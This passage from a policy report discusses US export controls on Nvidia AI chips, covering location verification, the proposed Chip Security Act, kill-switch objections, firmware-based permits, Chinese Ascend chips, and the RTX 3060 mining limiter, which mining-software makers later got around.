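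Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia could stop selling to them. Huang testified that it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for suspected smuggling, after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Weeks earlier, he had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed had deployed.

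Location checks help with smuggled chips but do little about rented ones. A GPU in Malaysia that a Shanghai laboratory rents will pass every location check because it is where it should be. To apply the new threshold, BIS needs the operator's customer records, which Fleet Intelligence does not collect.

### Proposals to make location checks compulsory

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress has not passed, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Supporters want the check to apply to every buyer because smugglers are unlikely to agree to a voluntary one.

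The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, opposes the bill. SIA (2026) objects to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argues that rushing them into law could reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips. Trust was already an issue in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip for China.

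Nvidia has separately opposed a stronger measure, a "kill switch" that would disable a chip remotely without its user's consent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Hackers or a hostile government might find a way to use such a switch. A location check is less dangerous because it only reports the chip's location, but the chip keeps working wherever it ends up.

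### Could a driver enforce the rule?

Nvidia could go further and make each GPU work only with a current permit. The permit would be a file, signed by Nvidia, that identifies one GPU by its serial number and expires after, for example, 90 days. This would control the chip itself with the kind of licence key used for chip-design software. A permit copied from Singapore to Shenzhen would not start a different GPU, and a GPU smuggled with its permit would stop working within 90 days.

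The check's strength would depend on which software performed it. A check in PyTorch or in the open part of Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the Linux kernel, would be useless, because anyone could delete it from the public source code and recompile. A check in the closed part of the driver would be harder to remove, but one person could publish a modified copy for everyone else to use. The best place for the check is the GPU's signed firmware. Even the open drivers written by outsiders load this firmware, so replacing the driver would not remove the check.

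A much simpler Nvidia restriction shows how such measures can fail. In February 2021 the company released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that slowed down when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said the restriction relied on the driver, the firmware and the chip together. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted it. By May 2022 the makers of mining software had restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. A permit tied to a serial number would be harder to avoid than mining-detection software, but the financial incentive to defeat it would also be larger.

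Offline machines are a harder problem. Banks, hospitals and armed forces keep some computers disconnected from the internet, and an expiring permit would make them fetch a new file every few months or lose the use of their GPUs. Each GPU would also need a tamper-resistant clock, since the owner of a disconnected server can set the date back. A permit without an expiry date would avoid both problems but would keep working after someone smuggled the chip. With expiring permits, lawful customers would also lose their computing power if Nvidia's permit service failed or a government ordered Nvidia to stop issuing permits to their country. An expiring permit is in effect a slow kill switch, so the objections to kill switches apply to it too.

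The check would not affect most chips already in use, because Nvidia sold them without it and owners can avoid it by keeping the old driver and firmware. It therefore makes sense only for future chips, as part of the hardware's design. On those chips, a driver or firmware check can enforce a control that PyTorch cannot, because it would restrict a particular chip. PyTorch and CUDA could still circulate freely.

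### Chinese chips

None of this works on chips that Nvidia or AMD did not make. Huawei has no reason to install Fleet Intelligence or ask for an American permit, and a laboratory that rents Ascend chips in China does not depend on an American supplier. Since May 2025, BIS has held that advanced Chinese chips are probably subject to the EAR, so it might argue that its new rule covers them too. But the rule depends on sellers and data centres fearing the loss of American chips, and a Chinese data centre full of Ascend chips has little reason to fear that.

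BIS also tried to limit the supply of Chinese-designed chips through the same rule. It narrowed how foreign chip factories can show that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre chip, and it now requires a licence for some advanced chips whose designers it has not approved or authorised. The changes make it harder for a Chinese company to have its chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. They do not stop Chinese factories from making them, although controls on chip-making equipment limit those factories' output.

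A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented Nvidia GPUs will have to compete with other Chinese companies for Ascend chips if it switches to them.
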